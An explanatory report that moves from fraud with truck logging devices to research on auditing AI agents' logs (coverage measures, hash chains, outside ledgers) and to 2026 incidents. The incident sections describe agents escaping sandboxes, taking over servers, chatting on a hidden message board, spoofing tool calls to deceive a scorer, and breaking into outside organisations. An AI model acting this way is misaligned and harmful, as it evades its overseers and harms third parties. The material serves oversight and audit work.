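Carriers choose and pay for their logging devices, so a maker can attract customers by offering one that is easy to cheat. FMCSA publishes a list of approved devices, but it has let makers certify their own products. *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that in 2024, after investigating a truck crash, the National Transportation Safety Board warned FMCSA to tighten its requirements so that carriers and drivers could not create fake logs.

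FMCSA revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, and announced a "complete overhaul" of its vetting in December. It said self-certification had made it easy to register non-compliant devices and bring back revoked ones. On 12 February 2026, Land Line's *ELD crack down continues as feds revoke nine devices* counted 992 approved devices and 332 revoked ones. The agency itself had removed 88 of the 332, and the other 244 were listed as "self-revoked".

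A manufacturer can stay in the market with another device after one is removed. FreightWaves' *3 of today's 10 FMCSA-revoked ELDs had already been pulled once* (2026) reports that OnTime Logs had one device removed in November 2025 and another, with a model number one digit higher, in July 2026. Evo ELD had a device removed in October 2025. FMCSA revoked another of the company's devices, with the next identifier in sequence, the following July, by which time the company had changed its name to Ev ELD.

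The largest action came on 12 November 2026, when FMCSA revoked 121 logging devices. Makers withdrew another 12. Officials described three kinds of fraud, according to Land Line's *A 'historic' crackdown*. Support staff erased driving time and invented rest periods while the truck was moving, somebody uploaded false logs during a roadside inspection, and some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour.

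The impossible speeds appear when a driver shortens the recorded time but not the distance. A 520-mile trip at 65 miles an hour takes eight hours, but if the driver records only four, the log shows a speed of 130 miles an hour. An inspector can detect this by dividing distance by time. The other two kinds of fraud may leave a log that looks normal, so an inspector would need a second source to expose them, such as a fuel receipt, a toll record or the warehouse's record of when the truck left.

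FMCSA had already revoked 60 devices earlier in 2026, so the total by mid-November was 181. That total reflects the agency's enforcement and gives little idea of how much cheating there was. FMCSA did not publish its reason for removing each of the 121 devices, and some may have failed technical requirements. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports that one of them was back on the approved list within a week. The total also doesn't show how many trucks used the devices, or how many of those trucks' drivers cheated.

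Carriers had until 12 January 2027 to replace the other 120. Until then, FMCSA told their drivers to use paper logs or logging software, so an honest driver with a revoked device might go back to the kind of record the mandate was meant to replace. The agency also planned to propose new device rules that might end self-certification.

### Hours, fatigue and unpaid waiting

Drivers' main objection is that the log measures the wrong thing, which better devices would not fix. It records how long a driver has worked, but not whether the driver slept. A driver can legally drive for 11 hours after lying awake all night, and must stop when the time runs out even if still feeling fresh. Most long-distance drivers are also paid by the mile. The driver in the example earned nothing for six hours at the warehouse unless the customer or carrier paid separately for the delay, and the warehouse lost nothing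 by causing it.

FMCSA defends the mandate by arguing that drivers who keep to the hours limits are less likely to be fatigued, and that electronic records are harder to falsify and save inspectors time. This is reasonable as far as it goes, because a limit on hours is easier to enforce than a limit on tiredness. When FreightWaves asked about detention and parking for *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, the agency said it had considered comments on both. When it sought views on revising the device rules in 2022, it received more than a thousand comments, in which many truckers argued that the mandate was not making roads safer.

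Some of FMCSA's recent measures address the pressure on drivers more directly. The agency says it has put more than $300 million into truck parking grants since April 2025, and it has introduced two pilot programmes to test whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules. One lets participants pause the 14-hour clock, and the other lets them divide their rest in more ways. A pause would let the driver in the example nap, or recover some of the time lost to waiting, without driving faster. It could also lengthen the day for a driver whose dispatcher treats every pause as time to make up, so the pilots will need to measure sleep and crashes as well as hours.

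## Tests of how complete the records of AI agents are

A truck's logging device takes some of its data from the engine, but an AI agent's log often has no such outside input. The harness that carries out the agent's actions usually also writes the log, which may be the only record of the run.

### One agent run and who can record it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asks an agent for a spreadsheet of next week's weather forecast. The harness, which the paper calls the runtime, sends the model a list of messages containing the request, standing instructions, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a weather service and a place.

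The model can't contact the weather service itself, so the harness reads the reply, calls the service, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. The next reply might contain a request for a tool that writes the spreadsheet. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches its step limit.

| Stage | What happens | Who could record it besides the harness |
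|---|---|---|
| Model reply | The model proposes a tool call | The company that serves the model, or a program placed between the model and the harness |
| Tool call | The harness runs the tool | The operating system, which can log each process that starts |
| Effect | A file changes or an email leaves | The file system, a mail gateway or the outside service |
| Log entry | The harness writes down what happened | Usually nobody, unless another program copies the log as it grows |

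An agent's action can go missing from the log at several stages. The harness may reject the model's proposed call without recording it, or run a call without logging it. A tool can also report success for something it never did, which makes the log inaccurate rather than incomplete. Failed attempts matter too, because a company would want to know that its agent had tried to delete a database.

### Missing actions and missing fields

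In the April 2026 preprint *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues propose one measure for actions missing from a log and another for details missing from its entries. The action coverage rate measures coverage of the relevant actions in a single run, including tool calls, file operations, database queries and approvals.

action coverage rate = relevant actions with any trace in the log / all relevant actions

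Record fidelity covers only the actions that reached the log. It is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct each action that are still in the log, averaged over those actions.

Suppose an agent sends ten emails, and an investigator needs six fields to reconstruct each one: the time, sender, recipient, attachment, approver and delivery result. The log has entries for eight of the emails, and each entry contains three of the six fields. The action coverage rate is 8/10, or 80%, and the record fidelity is 3/6, or 50%. The log therefore contains 24 of the 60 fields needed, or 40%. A log could reach 100% coverage by recording only that the agent had used its email tool ten times.

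The total of ten emails in this calculation can't come from the log or the harness that wrote it. Someone with only the log would count eight emails and find an entry for each. Measuring coverage therefore requires a second source, or a test in which the researchers already know what the agent did.

Record fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when the log lacks the one field needed to check a rule. Suppose a company allows its agent to email only addresses on an approved list. If the log has entries for all ten emails but never includes the recipient, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 5/6, or 83%, but nobody can tell from the log whether any of the emails followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable, a third outcome alongside "comply" and "violate". Logging more emails in the same format would not help, but another entry that contained the addresses would.

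The paper calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the paper's definition of a decidable rule. The result applies only to rules that software can check mechanically. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer may remain undecidable even when every field is present, because someone has to judge what the words reveal.

### Sixteen frameworks and no outside record

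In the September 2026 preprint *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues asked whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check its record afterwards. They first searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that ran the agent. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind. The other three kept a log that is only added to, but the software that ran the agent also wrote the log, and in one case computed a checksum over it.

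A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit. Two people re-judged other parts of the audit and agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 points. This was one point short of the standard that Dai and colleagues had set in advance, so they based no claims on those parts. The two people did not re-judge the finding about outside verification, but it is easy to challenge because the code is public and a single counterexample would disprove it.

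The audit covers only frameworks with public code, which excludes Claude Code. Four of the 16 frameworks had received five or fewer changes in the previous year. The finding describes what comes with the software, and a company that deploys one of these frameworks may also keep its own network or database logs, which would not appear in the framework's code.

### What a hash chain can prove

Some developers protect a log with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, so if somebody later rewrites entry 2, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so a careful operator regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside party, a practice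 called anchoring.

Suppose the harness carries out three actions but logs only the first and third. It writes the third action as entry 2, which includes the fingerprint of entry 1. The chain is valid because nobody changed an entry after the harness wrote it.

Dai and colleagues tested the records of aider, a program that helps people write code. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the log left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

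In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combine a hash chain with fingerprints anchored on a public blockchain. Their system detected every entry that they edited, deleted or reordered after recording. However, they list completeness as an explicit "non-goal", because an action that never reaches the recorder leaves no entry to protect.

Records can also omit tool calls unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used research program for fixing software, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends more than one in a reply, the program rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call contains an argument the program does not accept. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, the unmodified program left tool calls out of the records of 19 of 28 runs.

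The harness had rejected these calls, so the records omitted attempts but no actual effects. That is less serious than an unrecorded deletion, but anyone checking whether the agent had tried something forbidden would get the wrong answer. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 (9%) that would mislead a reader, nearly all from one program, SWE-agent. The misleading records looked as orderly as the rest, so a reader could not tell which ones had gaps.

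### How well people and models can read a record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would still notice that a record doesn't make sense. They had five harnesses carry out 14 programming tasks, twice each, for up to seven minutes per run. They modelled eight of the tasks on faults from real companies. In one, a "dry run" option that should change nothing writes data, and in another, a program reports success for work it has not done. The other six were bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of problems from open-source software.

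The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in the main set of 140 runs. Three models then read the records, the output of the failing test from before the run, and the final code changes. They had to describe the agent's steps, name the fault it had worked on, and judge whether anyone had altered the record.

With the records, the three models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But the models overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and say whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. A mechanical rule checked who had written each passage and counted tool output as support, even though the harness had filed that output itself. By this generous standard, 69%, 41% and 48% of the quoted passages had support. The models' own figures were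 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher.

To test whether readers notice changes, the researchers copied 115 records and altered each copy in one place, by removing something, changing something or adding something that had not happened. They made the changes subtle by revising their method until a strong model that saw both versions could not reliably pick out the altered one.

| Reader | Altered copies judged to be altered | Clean originals judged to be altered |
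|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered records. Even a 5% rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong when alterations are rare. If ten records in 1,000 were altered, a reader with Claude's rates would flag about five of those ten and about 50 of the other 990. Only about one in eleven flagged records would have been altered.

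Omissions were especially hard to spot. The researchers showed Claude and DeepSeek the false records from the aider test, mixed with honest records of the same tasks, and asked whether each was faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 records with an invented sentence. DeepSeek flagged 11 of them, the same number as for honest records, so this result shows no ability to tell the two apart.

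### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues used a second record instead of a better reader. They ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and kept a ledger there that the harness could not write to. The ledger records activity at two points that the harness cannot bypass. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every process that starts and every file that changes.

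Software then compares the ledger and the harness's log in both directions, as auditors do when they match home-care visits with bills. It looks for omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and for inventions or rewrites, which appear only in the log. Each log format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to divide the file into comparable pieces, and a list of exemptions for text that the harness itself legitimately writes.

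The most convincing test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 and three harnesses. The researchers set every rule and exemption before the first run. They then altered copies of 66 of the records, and the software examined each record without access to any other version of it. It reported 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions found real gaps in 15 of them, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

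| Runs | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, run later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses, some exemptions written afterwards | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The last row shows only one false alarm because the researchers added exemptions after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the software flagged 37 of those 115 clean records, so they repeated the test with everything fixed in advance. An auditor who applies the method to an unfamiliar log format might get a similar number of false alarms at first.

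Zero in 84 also leaves room for some errors. If the true rate of false alarms were 3.5%, the chance of seeing none in 84 independent records would be

(1 − 0.035)^84 = 0.05,

or 5%. A company with thousands of runs a day could still have many false alarms to look into. But the zero did not come from a check that accepts everything. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different run, the software flagged all 199.

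The ledger's two parts, the record of model traffic and the record of processes, also fill gaps in each other. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result as the log. The record of processes showed that the test had failed. It exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and it raised no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

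Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to write inventions that the check would miss. The original check missed 35 of 100 attempts over two rounds, and all 35 were of one kind. A one-line repair after the first round caught all 50 attempts in the second, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. An auditor should expect to revise the rules as people or models learn how they work.

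Giving the models the ledger as well changed the rate at which they named the fault by two points or less in the main runs. The models did not use the ledger to look for alterations in that experiment, so the result is not directly comparable with the software's. But it fits what happened at Toamasina, where GasyNet found the withheld declarations because it compared two lists line by line every day.

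The study covers five harnesses, 14 short programming tasks and one operator. An agent that negotiates with suppliers for a month would produce longer records and act through more services. Claude Sonnet 5 read records of runs that it had driven itself, though it named the fault at a similar rate when other models drove the runs (83% and 88%). The ledger recorded whether a process succeeded or failed but not everything the process printed, so it was not enough to confirm all of a tool's output.

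### Why a log cannot vouch for its own completeness

In the experiments, hash chains missed particular omissions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., October 2026 preprint) argues that no analysis of such a log could do better. The argument concerns claims such as "a person approved every external email". It assumes that the company being audited writes the agent's log and can leave actions out. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the company's agent team cannot alter that record. A method of judging claims is "sound" if it never confirms a false claim or rejects a true one, though it may answer "undecidable".

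No sound method can confirm that a person approved every email an agent sent in a month if an unapproved email could be missing from the agent's log and leave no trace in any independent record. The auditor would have the same records whether or not such an email was sent, so any method based on those records would give the same verdict in both cases. A method that confirmed the claim when it was true would also confirm it when it was false.

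Signatures and hash chains do not affect the argument. The missing email changes none of the entries they protect, so the signatures in the second month are as valid as those in the first.

This is a strict standard. Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and the idea of an error too small to matter, which auditors of company accounts both rely on. Suppose an outside observer picks 300 of an agent's actions at random, records them separately and finds all 300 in the log. If the log omitted 1% of actions, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that the omission rate was below 1%. This is useful evidence, but an agent that sends 10,000 emails could still have dozens missing from its log. The test also depends on the observer's separate record, which supports the argument that completeness has to be tested from outside.

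The proof therefore means that no one can be certain the records are complete, though there can still be good reason to believe they are. It is useful in practice because it shows that stronger signatures cannot provide that reason, however much a company spends on them.

### Four emails at the gateway and three in the log

Zhao and colleagues apply the argument to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check this, the firm has to state which version of its policy applies, which emails and dates the claim covers, which records the auditor will use, who writes them, and how the auditor will decide whether the claim is true. The revised claim is that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person approved the recipient and the exact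 attachment beforehand.

The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account, and the authorisation server has no approval for the fourth.

| Possible origin of the fourth email | Did the agent break the rule? |
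|---|---|
| The agent sent it by a route that its log does not cover | Yes, if the server's list of approvals is complete |
| The agent sent it normally, and the log lost the entry | Yes, on the same condition |
| A person used the same account | No, because the claim covers only the agent's emails |

The correct verdict on this email is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. The gateway could provide such a record for future emails by logging which program connects to it. If the agent sent all four emails, its action coverage rate for them is 75%, which nobody could have calculated from its log alone.

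Another email in Zhao and colleagues' example has no recorded approval, but the server's log for the relevant hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage. The approval may have been given and its record lost, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The firm would still have to explain why it lost the log.

The claim that every March delivery was approved takes much less evidence to disprove than to confirm. In March, the agent also sent a document to a press address. Both the gateway and the agent's log show the email, but the only confirmation in the log came from the agent's own chat window, and the complete list of approvals has no entry for it. That one email disproves the claim. To confirm it, an auditor would have to match every March delivery with an approval and know that no email had bypassed the gateway.

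Zhao and colleagues invented these records for teaching and have not tested the method on a real agent. The chapter also shares several authors with *Auditable Agents* and cites the 28 aider runs from *Hearsay*, so its agreement with those two works is not independent confirmation. All three are preprints, although a condensed version of *Auditable Agents* appears in conference proceedings. Readers can check the proof without trusting anyone's data, but whether its assumptions fit a particular company is an empirical question.

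### Whether every action passes the gateway

The assumption most likely to fail is that every relevant action passes through the component that keeps the second record. A mail gateway records only email. If the agent can also upload files or post messages, a document could leave the firm without appearing in the gateway's log. The claim about email could then be true, but the firm still wouldn't know whether documents were leaving without approval. Similarly, if an electronic logging rule exempts old trucks, the resulting figures describe only the trucks it covers.

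In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues enforced the assumption by confining each agent to a network whose only exit led through the program that kept the ledger. No other outside connection succeeded. This is practical for an agent that edits code for seven minutes. An office assistant may need a calendar, a browser, shared storage and a payment service. The company would have to route each of them through a recorder or keep a separate record for it, and each added service is one more that it could fail to cover.

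Bindschaedler and colleagues' system also doesn't record actions that bypass the gateway. They suggest running the gateway on special hardware that can prove to outsiders which version of the software it is running, so that an operator could not switch off or modify the recorder unnoticed. They leave this to future work and acknowledge that the hardware's keys could be compromised.

The second record also has to come from someone independent of the party under suspicion. Zhao and colleagues treat a gateway run by another team at the same firm as independent, which is reasonable when the firm is checking its agent team. It is less reasonable when a customer accuses the whole firm, since both teams work for it. In *Hearsay*, the person running the sandbox could in principle have rewritten the ledger, so the researchers retrieved OpenAI's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs.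 Every copy was identical to the ledger's. A model company's copies can confirm what the model received and replied, but they do not show what happened on the customer's computers.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, which is clearly too generous. The aider test shows how easily software can write a sentence that the model never produced. The impossibility result holds without this assumption, because a log that may contain inventions is even less trustworthy. However, an agent's log becomes weaker evidence in the agent's favour. An auditor would notice an entry for an action that never took place only by checking the log's entries against the ledger, rather than the ledger's entries against the log.

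### Cost, privacy and retention

Recording an agent's tool calls can add little to its running time. Nian and colleagues report the delay caused by Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a company's rules before the call runs and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply, so Aegis would add roughly eight seconds to a 1,000-call run that lasts between 17 minutes and eight hours.

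False alarms would probably be a bigger problem than the delay. In a separate test, Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, the agent with 1,000 calls would be interrupted needlessly about 12 times, and some of those calls could wait hours for a person to approve them. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

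Recording events without checking the record takes fewer resources. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system took about 48 microseconds per event, mostly in simulated workloads. It stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, so 100,000 events fill about 51 megabytes. A ledger that can expose omissions takes more space because it needs the full text of what passed between the harness and the model. In the GPT-5.5 runs and the later runs under the same rules, the ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked. It was actually 2.78 times their size, because two of the harnesses rewrite their entire log at every step and the researchers kept every version.

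The privacy objection is harder to answer. An agent that handles medical appointments or job applications puts personal details into its messages, and an outside ledger stores a second copy of those details. Nian and colleagues accept that full records can conflict with laws requiring companies to collect as little personal data as possible, and they offer no tested solution.

Encryption can limit who reads the copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of 1,000 and keep the rest private. The system derives these keys from a batch key, and anyone who obtains it can read the whole batch, so this privacy depends on cooperation. The company can also make a batch unreadable by destroying its key, while the fingerprints remain as proof that the events existed. Whether this counts as deletion under European privacy law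 depends on the circumstances.

Deleting data can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the document firm erases recipients' addresses after 30 days, and a client complains after 90 that the agent sent a file to a stranger. The log may still contain a validly signed entry for every email but no longer show whether the client is right. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can see them and for how long. To follow that advice, a company has to decide which questions it may later need to answer, and do so before it starts deleting data.

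## What incidents and surveys show about unmonitored AI agents

Four incidents that came to light in 2026 show, at least in part, who notices when an agent gets into somebody else's computers, which short programming tasks in a sealed environment can't show. In the three best-documented incidents, OpenAI or Anthropic was running its own models internally when agents entered outsiders' systems. The dates come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts and, for the last two incidents, from press reports.

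| Incident | Unauthorised access | First known sign inside the company | Company identified the access | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | About 26 May, in earlier runs | 20 July | 20 July, after it had found the intrusion itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Earliest in April, exact day unknown | 23 July | 24 July | Notices sent 27 July, one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 30 July |
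| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unknown | 11 or 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | 23–24 September |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September |

The table includes only incidents that somebody found. If an agent entered a system in April and nobody has noticed it yet, it isn't in the table, so the typical delay before discovery is probably longer than the delays shown here.

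### Alerts that did not stop the test

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI says it was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents reached the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software packages, then searched Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for material about the test.

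People at OpenAI had seen warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through the package server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

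Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. An alert in June, two weeks before the breach, reached people who understood roughly what the agents were doing. A more complete log would not have helped them much because, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board's importance at the time.

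Some of the activity was not monitored. OpenAI checks its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. It had focused these checks on agents that write code for its staff, not on research workloads such as ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and an alert in June had not stopped the agents.

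OpenAI found its connection to an intrusion at Hugging Face by comparing records. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day only as a customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on 19 July led responders to files that agents had stored with an outside service, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which also found the name of OpenAI's server.

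### The message board as a second record

Because the agents' messages survived on the package server, outsiders could check how complete OpenAI's transcripts were. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

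The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives that estimate a margin of error of about six percentage points. Much of the missing activity seems to have been lost by accident, because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and wiped recent entries. Some agents tried to trigger resets, but the investigators found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period they examined.

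The 90% applies only to activity on that board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, so an agent that communicated only in other ways could be missing from both records. The investigators found some messages elsewhere, though they believe these were a small minority.

Wijk and colleagues also found false entries. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had "spoofed", meaning the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and the steps that set up the deception remained visible, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

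OpenAI, by contrast, says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the transcripts it gave the investigators, but neither report establishes whether they did. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The investigators' evidence is specific, so at least one set of OpenAI's records very probably contains false entries.

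The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. Their reasoning shows that they falsified these entries because they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. The investigators saw no attempts to deceive human readers. The warehouse guards who scanned photographed codes also falsified a record because they expected it to be checked.

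The investigation was independent within limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The problem extends beyond this investigation. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for safety research, reports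 that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI and warns that people may struggle to verify the result (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

### Breaches that reviewers found months later

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that hosted the tests. In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

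In four of those runs, it attacked a company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

Reviewers began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, so the transcripts contained enough to reveal them. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been available for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have read the transcripts more thoroughly. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. The public registry that hosted the malicious package automatically removed it after about an hour, but nobody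 traced it to Claude at the time.

The six runs that reviewers found among 141,006 in one company's cybersecurity tests amount to about one in 23,500. This figure is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave. The tests instructed Claude to break into something, and its safeguards against misuse were off.

OpenAI also found the Medicare incident retrospectively. An agent researching medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

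The access took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, 54 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and test runs. OpenAI took another 30 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible.

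OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public reports security flaws, and almost 36 hours passed before staff read it. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the breach for nine days. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened only the first 54 of the 84 days between the access and the email. The portal's owner might have noticed the access sooner, and an Australian inquiry is examining why government systems did not detect it.

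Much less is known about the German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked the site, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, OpenAI had detected the incident weeks before confirming it.

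In each of the three better-documented incidents, records existed, but staff misjudged an alert or nobody read the transcripts in time. None shows an agent escaping notice because its log lacked an entry. The wiki reports give too little detail to show what the logs contained.

### How much developers say they monitor

OpenAI says it is expanding chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It has extended the checks to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures address the failure of 27 June more directly than a better log would.

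OpenAI's report gives no figure for the share of workloads the company already monitors. Such a figure would be hard to interpret without knowing what the company had counted. A developer could monitor 99% of its workloads and still leave out its cybersecurity tests, which involve the agents most likely to break into something.

Wide coverage also produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads 200,000 runs a day and wrongly pages staff about one in 10,000 of them, or 20 a day. If each false page takes half an hour to dismiss, staff spend ten hours a day on them, and people who have dismissed 20 alerts may be too quick to dismiss the next.

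Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing, which they often do at present. OpenAI found that its models reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer, and the investigators noticed that agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning even while tampering with tool calls. The investigators were not sure why, so it would be unwise to assume that future models will be as open.

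Public documents reveal more about what AI agents can do than about who checks them. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other public sources on AI agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of the 63 sources. Only four clearly described a check independent of the agent, and only two clearly described a way to recover from a harmful action. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and developers may have controls they do not describe in public.

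The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which academic researchers documented 30 prominent agents, also found that developers had published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them. This figure measures openness about testing, so a developer that publishes no results might still keep excellent logs.

### Staff who use AI without telling anyone

Employees can also use AI in ways that no company log records. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Almost half said they had used AI against company policy, for example by uploading sensitive company information to free public tools.

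These figures depend on whether people recognise misconduct and are willing to admit it. Someone who fears dismissal may deny using a chatbot even in an anonymous survey. Others may not know that their employer forbids it, and only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Hiding AI use is also not the same as breaking a rule. A copywriter who is allowed to use a chatbot may keep quiet about it to look more skilled, and another may openly use a banned tool. The survey also asked about AI tools in general, so it does not show how many employees run agents that can act on their own.

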